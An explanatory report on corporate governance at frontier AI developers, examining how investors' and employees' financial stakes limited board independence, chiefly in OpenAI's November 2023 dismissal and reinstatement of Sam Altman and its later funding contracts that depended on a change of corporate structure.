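# How investor and employee financial interests affect governance and board independence at AI developers

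## How boards, shares and money share control of an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Like any other company, each has a board of directors with the legal power to choose the chief executive and to decide whether a product goes on sale. The founders of both companies believed that AI could do great harm and that the pursuit of profit might lead a company to put the public at risk, so they took the unusual step of giving people with no financial stake in the business seats on the board or power over it.

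Investors, employees and suppliers still care a great deal about what these boards decide. Many of them have no vote on directors, but they can withhold money or stop working, and the company can't operate without money or staff. The problem became widely known in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

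### What a board does and who chooses it

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the basic rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, the directors pick and oversee the chief executive, who hires everyone else. The board normally decides matters by a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting. The law textbook Open Casebook explains that shareholders do not run the company.

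Shareholders control who sits on the board. By default, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that a Delaware court reaffirmed in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

A company's charter can give one class of shares its own seats on the board. Because of such an arrangement, share counts alone did not show who controlled Anthropic just before its stock market listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the board's seven seats at that time: holders of common stock elected two directors, investors with voting preferred stock elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, had the right to fill the other four.

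### What directors owe, and to whom

Every director has a legal duty of care and loyalty, called a fiduciary duty, which requires them to find out enough before deciding and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. Ordinary companies, public benefit corporations and nonprofits differ mainly in whose interests their directors must serve.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interest, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. A board could still hold back a dangerous AI model because a disaster would ruin the company. It would have a harder time defending the same decision if the disaster would harm other people while the shareholders profited.

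A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's main business became a PBC in October 2025.

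Few people can enforce this broad duty. A PBC's directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a $2 billion holding. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% of the shares or $2 million in stock, whichever is less, so many more shareholders can sue.

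Those who do sue face a test that favors directors. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this test in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, a dispute over a financing deal that gave lenders control of a PBC. Under the *Revlon* standard, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not apply to a PBC. The shareholders lost because they complained only about the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests they had to balance.

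This freedom lets directors of an AI company who have properly considered everyone's interests either delay a profitable model for safety's sake or release it. Anthropic made much the same point when it introduced its trust, saying that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Directors also have few court decisions on their duties to guide them, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, even though nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to do so soon.

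A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must advance its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they do not. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, counted this among the main safeguards the public stood to lose. A nonprofit's governing documents may provide for members who elect the board, or they may let the directors choose their own successors, in which case no outsider can vote the directors out.

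### Three sides of board independence

Board independence is the ability of directors to decide against the wishes of management, investors or staff. It depends legally on who appoints and removes the directors, financially on what the directors own, and practically on what the company would lose from a decision, whoever makes it.

A director can be independent of management and still have a strong financial interest in the company's share price. Suppose a partner in a venture capital fund sits on an AI company's board. She has never worked for the company, and the chief executive cannot remove her. But her fund owns a tenth of the shares, and a six-month delay to a new model might cost the fund hundreds of millions of dollars.

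A retired professor who owns no shares, was appointed to the board by a nonprofit, and can be removed only by that nonprofit is legally and financially independent. But if the company has three months of cash left and its investors have said they will not pay for a delay, voting for one could close the company. He may still feel unable to cast that vote, even though nobody can punish him for it.

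Stock exchanges have their own tests of independence, which cover only part of this. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange must follow its Listed Company Manual, in which the NYSE (2026) requires a majority of independent directors. The board itself must determine that each of them has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically:

- a job at the company within the past three years
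- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company, apart from directors' fees and some pensions, in any twelve-month period of the past three years
- a current job at a business whose payments to or from the company, in any of the past three financial years, exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater

The last of these tests is weak for the suppliers that matter in AI. If a cloud computing firm has revenue of $300 billion, the 2% threshold is $6 billion. One of its employees could sit on the board of an AI developer that pays the firm $5 billion a year and pass the test, although the board would still have to judge whether the relationship was material.

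Owning shares, even a large number, does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. The exchange explains that its concern is independence from management. This approach makes sense if the risk is that executives will enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, because a director with a large holding has a strong reason to watch them. It helps less if executives and shareholders agree on something that harms everyone else. Similarly, under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, a director's shareholding alone does not create a conflict of interest in balancing profit against public benefit unless it would create one in an ordinary company.

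A listed company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or the fully independent committees that normally handle nominations and executive pay. It must still have an audit committee of at least three members, all of them independent. The Nasdaq exchange also exempts controlled companies from its requirement for an independent majority, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. A company without a controlling holder has a year after its first listing to assemble an independent majority.

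### OpenAI's structure before November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money while keeping the mission first. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn a return only up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond that.

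OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the front of the documents. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with the interests of investors and staff, including any decision to pay them.

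These rules did not exclude every director with financial ties to the company. Reid Hoffman was a director in 2019, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors. This gave him a weaker financial interest than a personal shareholding would have, because a charity's gains are not its founder's income.

OpenAI's structure came to include more companies over time. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure shortly before the 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit owned a company that controlled the for-profit side. The nonprofit, employees and investors held their interests through a holding company, which owned most of the operating business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in that business.

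OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders of the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from that month, reported that a majority of the directors could add or remove board members and that the board answered only to itself. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another. Removing an OpenAI director took four votes, so the three outsiders needed only one co-founder to vote with them.

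On paper, the board was about as independent as a board can be. The staff, however, had a financial stake in the company. OpenAI had promised them "startup-like equity", which it granted as profit participation units (PPUs). These were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares, and they vested over time. Since OpenAI had no profits to distribute, a unit was worth what someone would pay for it, and employees could not sell units on a stock exchange because the company was private.

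Employees usually got cash through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they and other holders can sell at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. The price depends on what the buyers think the company is worth. Employees waiting for a tender offer therefore had good reason to worry about anything that might scare buyers off, such as a fight between the board and the chief executive.

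OpenAI came to see its board's distance from funders as a fault, complaining in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. According to *Our structure*, OpenAI has since replaced its capped-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors.

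### Formal and real authority

A person or group can hold a right without being able to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) therefore distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Its examples include a board and its management.

In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks her own favourite. If she does not know them and he does, she approves his proposal, because she might well pick something worse on her own. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

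*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

where *B* is what she gains from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect when the subordinate chooses, and *g(E)* is what it costs her to become informed. The subordinate gets his way with probability *(1 − E)·e*. Take a board that understands one matter in five, and managers who understand nine in ten. Management then effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the questions, though the board could legally overrule it on every one.

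In the model, subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree. Part-time directors at a company that releases new AI models every few months face all three conditions.

Aghion and Tirole's theory covers only part of the problem at an AI company, because it is about information. In their model, a superior who knows which project she wants gets it. They leave resignations out of the main model because, under its assumptions, the superior's choice never makes the subordinate worse off than having no project. They note that a right to quit would naturally be included if her preferred project could impose a substantial loss on him. Dismissing a popular chief executive or shelving a finished product can impose such a loss on employees and investors. A board may then understand the decision and still hesitate,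 because it has to consider who will leave and what will remain of the company. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from actually intervening.

### How people without board votes gain influence

Investors can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy more shares, which they can do without a contract or a vote. This gives them leverage only if the company needs cash soon and cannot find it elsewhere, so one fund among twenty has little leverage on its own.

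Investors can also make a conditional investment, in which they promise a sum but pay it, or pay it in full, only if a stated event happens, such as a change in the company's legal form. The directors can still decide against the change, but they know beforehand that the company would then lose some or all of the promised money.

Employees can leave, or threaten to. A company can replace one engineer who resigns, but if most of its research staff go to a competitor together, they take the knowledge of how to build the product, and the shares of everyone who stays lose value.

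The last route is a contract, which may give an investor or lender the right to name a director or a consent right, meaning the power to block certain decisions without holding a majority of votes. Companies tend to grant these rights when they have very little cash. Unlike a refusal to invest, the rights keep their force when the company has plenty of cash.

*Drakes Landing* concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower had tried and failed to sell new shares in late 2024, and its existing debt terms required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock offered a rescue loan. In return, they wanted the option to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding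 round in 2021. Converting the debt would have raised their stake to about 85%. The final agreement also let them name seven directors, a majority of the board, and required their consent for new shares, further borrowing, mergers, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing.

Cooley describes a careful process by the company. The directors whom one of the lenders had placed on the board recused themselves from the vote on the terms. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, opened the company's records to other possible funders, and then approved the deal. Even the shareholders who sued conceded that the three were disinterested. The committee was legally and financially independent, but it still gave up control of the board because the company was about to run short of cash.

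### Why frontier developers are so exposed

Frontier developers need far more than the tens of millions of dollars MPower needed, and they need most of it before they have anything to sell. A company has to secure chips and data centres well before it trains a model, pay for the training, and then start on the next model while it is still selling the last one.

In 2019, when its new company had around 100 employees, OpenAI already expected to spend billions. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's listing documents showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure by October 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors to be patient while it burned through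 billions.

An AI developer whose costs exceed its revenue has to raise money repeatedly, and each time investors can refuse or set conditions. A software firm that covers its costs from sales can ignore an investor who refuses to put in more. If the developer's board holds back a finished model out of caution, the company loses income that would have helped cover its costs, so it needs outside money sooner.

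The sums involved also constrain the funders. An investor that has already put billions into the company may well accept a delayed model rather than let the developer go bankrupt, and a supplier that has built data centres for one customer cannot easily find another of the same size. A threat to withdraw is most believable from someone who has not yet paid or who has good alternatives.

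## The 2023 OpenAI share sale that depended on Sam Altman's return

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, many employees were a few weeks away from a large payment. Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to The Information, Thrive and other investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and existing investors. They had not yet sent the money.

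The buyers would have paid employees directly for their shares, so cancelling the sale would have hurt the employees without reducing OpenAI's own funds.

If OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion in shares, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Holdings varied widely. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000. The newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that key employees' units were about to be worth $10 million or more.

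Thrive also had an earlier investment to protect. Beltran (2023), in *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*, reported that the firm had invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier that year, at a valuation of $29 billion. If that stake grew in line with the company's valuation, it was worth about $385 million at the tender offer price.

### The dismissal

Much of the evidence about the next five days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. It went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Several witnesses had a financial interest in the outcome. Satya Nadella testified as chief executive of Microsoft, a defendant. Ilya Sutskever, who had cast the fourth vote against Altman, disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam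 Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, discussed his concerns with him and asked for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

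On 16 November these four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board. McCauley testified at trial that Altman had resisted oversight and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. In its public announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

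The directors had done little to prepare the people whose cooperation they would need. They told Murati the night before they fired Altman. She called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Brockman and several senior researchers resigned within hours.

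### What the investors could do

By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell in the tender offer had told The Information that they no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price. That night, The Information reported that the sale appeared safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Barely a day after the dismissal, anyone at OpenAI who followed the news could see that the sale might depend on who was chief executive.

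Thrive never publicly confirmed that the sale depended on Altman's return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* cited an unnamed person who said the firm was going ahead with the purchase on the assumption that it could lure Altman back, and that the plan could be in jeopardy if he stayed away. Thrive declined to comment. This account describes an expectation but does not show that the offer had a clause about Altman. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) was blunter, calling the deal "as good as dead" without him.

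Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later remembered Kushner as a source of comfort. Lightcap phoned him on the Friday expecting a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he could help. Both accounts can be true, because Thrive had no need to threaten anyone. Employees could work out for themselves that few investors would buy shares at an $86 billion valuation while the company was losing its leaders.

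The other venture investors had already invested their money, which left them in a weaker position than Thrive. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Tiger Global could press for Altman's return or back a new company under Altman and Brockman. Vinod Khosla said publicly that he was willing to back one, but that option disappeared once the two men agreed to join Microsoft. Some investors considered suing the directors. *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) also reported fears that OpenAI might become worthless.

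A lawsuit would have given these investors little leverage, because they had agreed to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns. It would also have been slow. Khosla expected a legal battle of many months if D'Angelo refused to give way, and by then OpenAI might have had no staff left.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI across several deals, far more than the venture funds, and its own products ran on OpenAI's models. It had no seat on the board, although its contracts gave it a say over some major decisions. If the researchers left for competitors, Microsoft would lose much of what it had paid for.

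On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion. That is about $32 million per employee and nearly twice Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI.

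According to Sutskever, the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

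Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, with colleagues he did not name. This was his second choice. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent anything similar from happening again. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's staff leaving for Microsoft's competitors.

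Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the board's position the most. Toner told the court that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it made the staff's threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

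An earlier exchange helps explain her reasoning. At a meeting, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A director who holds that view can resist almost any financial threat, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might do better to close than to continue under a chief executive it cannot trust.

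But Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's work would probably continue even if the company collapsed. The same researchers would work under the same leaders at an ordinary for-profit company, with no nonprofit board above them. If the directors held out, they could lose OpenAI without making anyone more cautious.

### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November employees circulated a letter to the board demanding that the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 500 people had signed by that morning. By Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), and the total eventually passed 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed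 and publicly apologised.

Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source, so the claim is weak. If it is true, the pressure from staff came partly from investors.

An employee who resigns alone in protest gives up her unvested units. If she expects most of her colleagues to go, staying becomes the riskier choice. Each new signature therefore gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. Microsoft's promise of jobs meant that employees would lose less by leaving, and it gave them all the same place to go.

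Signing the letter also committed nobody to leaving, since it said only that the signatories "may choose to resign" (Fortune, 2023). Some employees later admitted to Business Insider that they had little wish to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reproduced a former employee's comment that "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would, according to Best of AI's summary of the same reporting.

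### Could Microsoft have hired them all?

Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft did something similar on a much smaller scale when it hired two of the three co-founders of Inflection, another AI developer, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. The deal shows that Microsoft was willing and able to take on most of an AI company's staff quickly without buying the company.

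The Inflection deal is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it first appears. OpenAI had about eleven times as many employees as Inflection, and Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion was nearly forty times what it reportedly paid Inflection. Inflection's leaders also agreed to the deal and sold Microsoft the licence it wanted, whereas OpenAI's staff would have left against the directors' wishes. The directors could have challenged the move in court or disputed Microsoft's right to keep using OpenAI's technology.

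Still, losing a few hundred researchers and engineers would have been enough to cripple OpenAI, and Microsoft had strong reasons to hire them if the alternative was Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him. The threat to hire a large part of the staff was therefore credible, but it is much less certain that Microsoft would have taken on nearly 800 people at full value, or that most of them would have gone.

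### Why legal power was not enough

The board kept its legal power throughout these five days. No investor or employee had a vote that could remove a director. The directors used their authority again on Sunday to appoint Shear, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were still holding firm on Tuesday. Murati had texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". When they did give in, it was by their own decision. Bret Taylor, who became the chair, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

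The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person, make Thrive buy shares, or stop Microsoft from recruiting. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they kept formal authority but lost real authority. They lost it because of what others could do after the decision, not because they lacked information. They had a 52-page memo on it.

OpenAI's structure protected the board against pressure from investors, but not from employees who owned a large interest in the company and could leave together. McCauley told the court that when she joined in 2018 she understood the structure to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". The limit on returns, the warning to investors and the rule about directors' shareholdings all served that purpose.

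### What an employee stood to lose

Take an employee whose units were worth $1 million at the $86 billion valuation. If the price of a unit moves in proportion to the value of the company, then at the $29 billion valuation of earlier in 2023 the same units were worth

*$1,000,000 × 29 ÷ 86 ≈ $337,000*

or about $340,000. On paper she would be roughly $660,000 poorer, which is more than two years of the typical starting salary.

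This comparison uses $29 billion as the value to which OpenAI would have fallen, but that was only its last price before the boom. Investors who feared a total loss had a figure near zero in mind, but a company that kept its models and half its researchers might have been worth more than $29 billion. The calculation also leaves out any units or shares OpenAI issued in the meantime, which would make the price per unit rise more slowly than the company's total value.

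If the tender offer failed, our employee would still own her units but would have no buyer to turn them into cash. If it went ahead, she might have been able to sell only some of them. Moving to Microsoft would not have fully compensated her either, because Microsoft's estimate covered pay and unvested equity, and her vested units could still have become worthless after everyone left. OpenAI's longest-serving staff had the most to lose in this way and were also the hardest to replace.

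### How much of the revolt was about money?

One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". This is direct evidence of a financial motive, but it comes from one anonymous person out of more than 700, and there is no breakdown of the signatures by how much equity each person owned. Well over nine in ten employees signed, so the signers must have included both new hires and very rich employees.

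Loyalty to Altman explains some of what happened, especially the first resignations. Brockman and the researchers who left on Friday resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and their departure put the tender offer in greater danger. People who cared mainly about the sale would have stayed and kept quiet. Loyalty is a weaker explanation for why Murati wanted Altman back, since she had written a list of complaints about his management in September 2022 and supplied much of the evidence against him.

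Murati's own explanation, in testimony reported by Bensinger and Babu (2026), was that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Sutskever gave the same reason for changing sides and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's account (2026) of his testimony. He denied having worried that weekend about losing his equity, although his lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth.

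Sutskever's conduct gives some support to that denial, since he voted for a dismissal that put his own holding at risk. But he had not foreseen how the staff would react, so he may not have realised how large the risk was. For most employees, the two motives cannot be separated, because a collapse would have ended their research and wiped out their savings at the same time. Those who feared a collapse may not have known which loss mattered more to them.

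The board's silence strengthened every other pressure. Employees knew roughly what they would lose if Altman stayed away, and the directors had given them no reason to accept the loss. The signatories complained about how the board had acted, and Murati testified that it "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Nadella said he never got a clear explanation either. Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

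Toner put part of the blame on Murati. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". This is a former director's defence of her own decision, and the board could have explained itself without Murati. But the directors did lack a senior executive whom the staff trusted and who was prepared to say why Altman had to go.

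Peer pressure probably explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressed to sign. Adding a name to a list of 600 carried almost no risk, while anyone who refused could expect Altman to notice the few missing names if he returned. The final total therefore overstates how many people would have left, and it is weak evidence of how many believed the board was wrong.

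Money best explains why the revolt was so broad, since almost everyone at OpenAI had some at stake and a collapse threatened all of it, though it need not have been anyone's only motive. No one can know how many employees would have accepted the loss if the directors had given them reasons. Sutskever himself thought that the board had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive, so the episode does not prove that boards can never withstand financial pressure.

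### The new board

On Tuesday 21 November the two sides negotiated over who would replace the directors. Altman consulted Nadella and other Microsoft executives by text message during the talks. They discussed 14 possible directors and turned down at least two. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views.

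That last point is legally correct but understates Nadella's influence, since the directors were trying to prevent a mass departure to his company. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he did not think the challenge was safety. He thought the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

The settlement was still a compromise. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but did not immediately regain their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned him that this put his future in the hands of Summers, whom Smith called "too risky". So Microsoft found the new board acceptable but did not expect to control it.

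With Altman back, the tender offer was on track again at the same $86 billion valuation, and The Information expected it to close the following month.

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The day it published the summary, OpenAI announced that Altman was rejoining the board, along with three new directors. One of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, was among the people Nadella had suggested.

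If the finding about safety is right, the episode shows investors and employees reversing a decision about who should run the company, with no specific safety measure at stake. The directors who made the decision saw a closer connection to safety. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment that was "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Even if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind, a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety.

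Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that her biggest concern was that the investigators had not told the public what had really happened. She is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the court that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

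## Investment that depends on a change of corporate structure

The directors who took over after Altman's return soon came under pressure from the terms of investors' contracts. From October 2024, OpenAI's investors could pay less than they had promised or ask for their money back if the company did not change its legal structure by an agreed date. The board could see these consequences in advance, whereas in 2023 investors and employees had reacted to a decision already made, in ways nobody could be sure of beforehand.

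### How a conditional investment works

Suppose a fund promises $100 million to a company that a nonprofit controls. It pays $20 million at once and will pay the other $80 million in a year if the company has become an ordinary corporation by then. If it has not, the fund will pay only $30 million more. If the nonprofit's directors vote against the change, the company loses $50 million in funding.

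A smaller second instalment affects only money the company has not yet received. Some contracts go further and turn the money already paid into debt, which the company must repay, usually with interest, before its shareholders get anything. Others let the investor demand a refund, which is the harshest outcome for a company that loses money every month, because it has probably spent the cash and would need new investors to repay the old ones.

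Investors often make an investment depend on a change of corporate structure by using a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares when a stated event happens. If the event never happens, the investor remains a lender.

A condition on investment puts pressure on directors only if they can decide whether it is met. A change of corporate structure needs the board's consent, so an investor who makes an instalment depend on one is in effect paying for a particular vote. An instalment that depends on sales reaching $1 billion does not create this pressure, because the board cannot produce the sales by voting.

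### The October 2024 round

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion through convertible notes in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), Thrive Capital led the round, which also included Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and Khosla Ventures. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that the funding depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company that the nonprofit board no longer controlled and removing the limit on investors' returns.

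Accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI failed to restructure. Axios reported that investors could ask for their money back if the changes were not complete within two years, by October 2026. The Canadian newsletter The Peak, citing documents that the New York Times had seen, wrote that the money would convert to debt. ThePrint mentioned a right to claw back the capital or renegotiate the valuation. National Technology News' *Open AI’s huge valuation reportedly requires massive corporate restructuring* mentioned only renegotiation, probably to a lower valuation.

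These reports rely on unnamed sources or on documents that only journalists had seen, but they may all describe the same contract. A note that never converts remains a debt, and an investor who can demand repayment can instead offer to convert at a lower valuation. If the notes converted at half the agreed valuation, each investor would get about twice the share of the company.

OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024) announced that $6.6 billion in new funding and an unused $4 billion credit line gave the company access to more than $10 billion. The investors' right to a refund therefore covered over 60% of the money OpenAI had available. ThePrint reported that OpenAI was on course to lose more than $5 billion in 2024. At that rate, it would have spent the investors' money well before October 2026.

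### SoftBank's 2025 agreement

In the next round, which was six times as large, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. It planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors, leaving $30 billion for itself. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first payment would be $10 billion in April and the second up to $30 billion in December.

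The larger second payment depended on OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary completing "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which profits are paid to those with a claim on them. Under the existing arrangement, the claims of investors and employees were capped, and all profit above the caps went to the nonprofit. The recapitalization meant replacing those claims with uncapped shares.

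If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would fall to $10 billion and the total to $20 billion. Co-investors could add up to $10 billion to that total, because a clause barred SoftBank from using their money to reduce its own $10 billion payment. CNBC's source, in a report carried by NBC Philadelphia, expected this to happen, with SoftBank's part falling from $30 billion to $20 billion and the co-investors' part staying at $10 billion.

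| Outcome | First payment | Second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restructures in time | $10bn | $30bn | $40bn |
| It does not, but co-investors add $10bn | $10bn | $20bn | $30bn |
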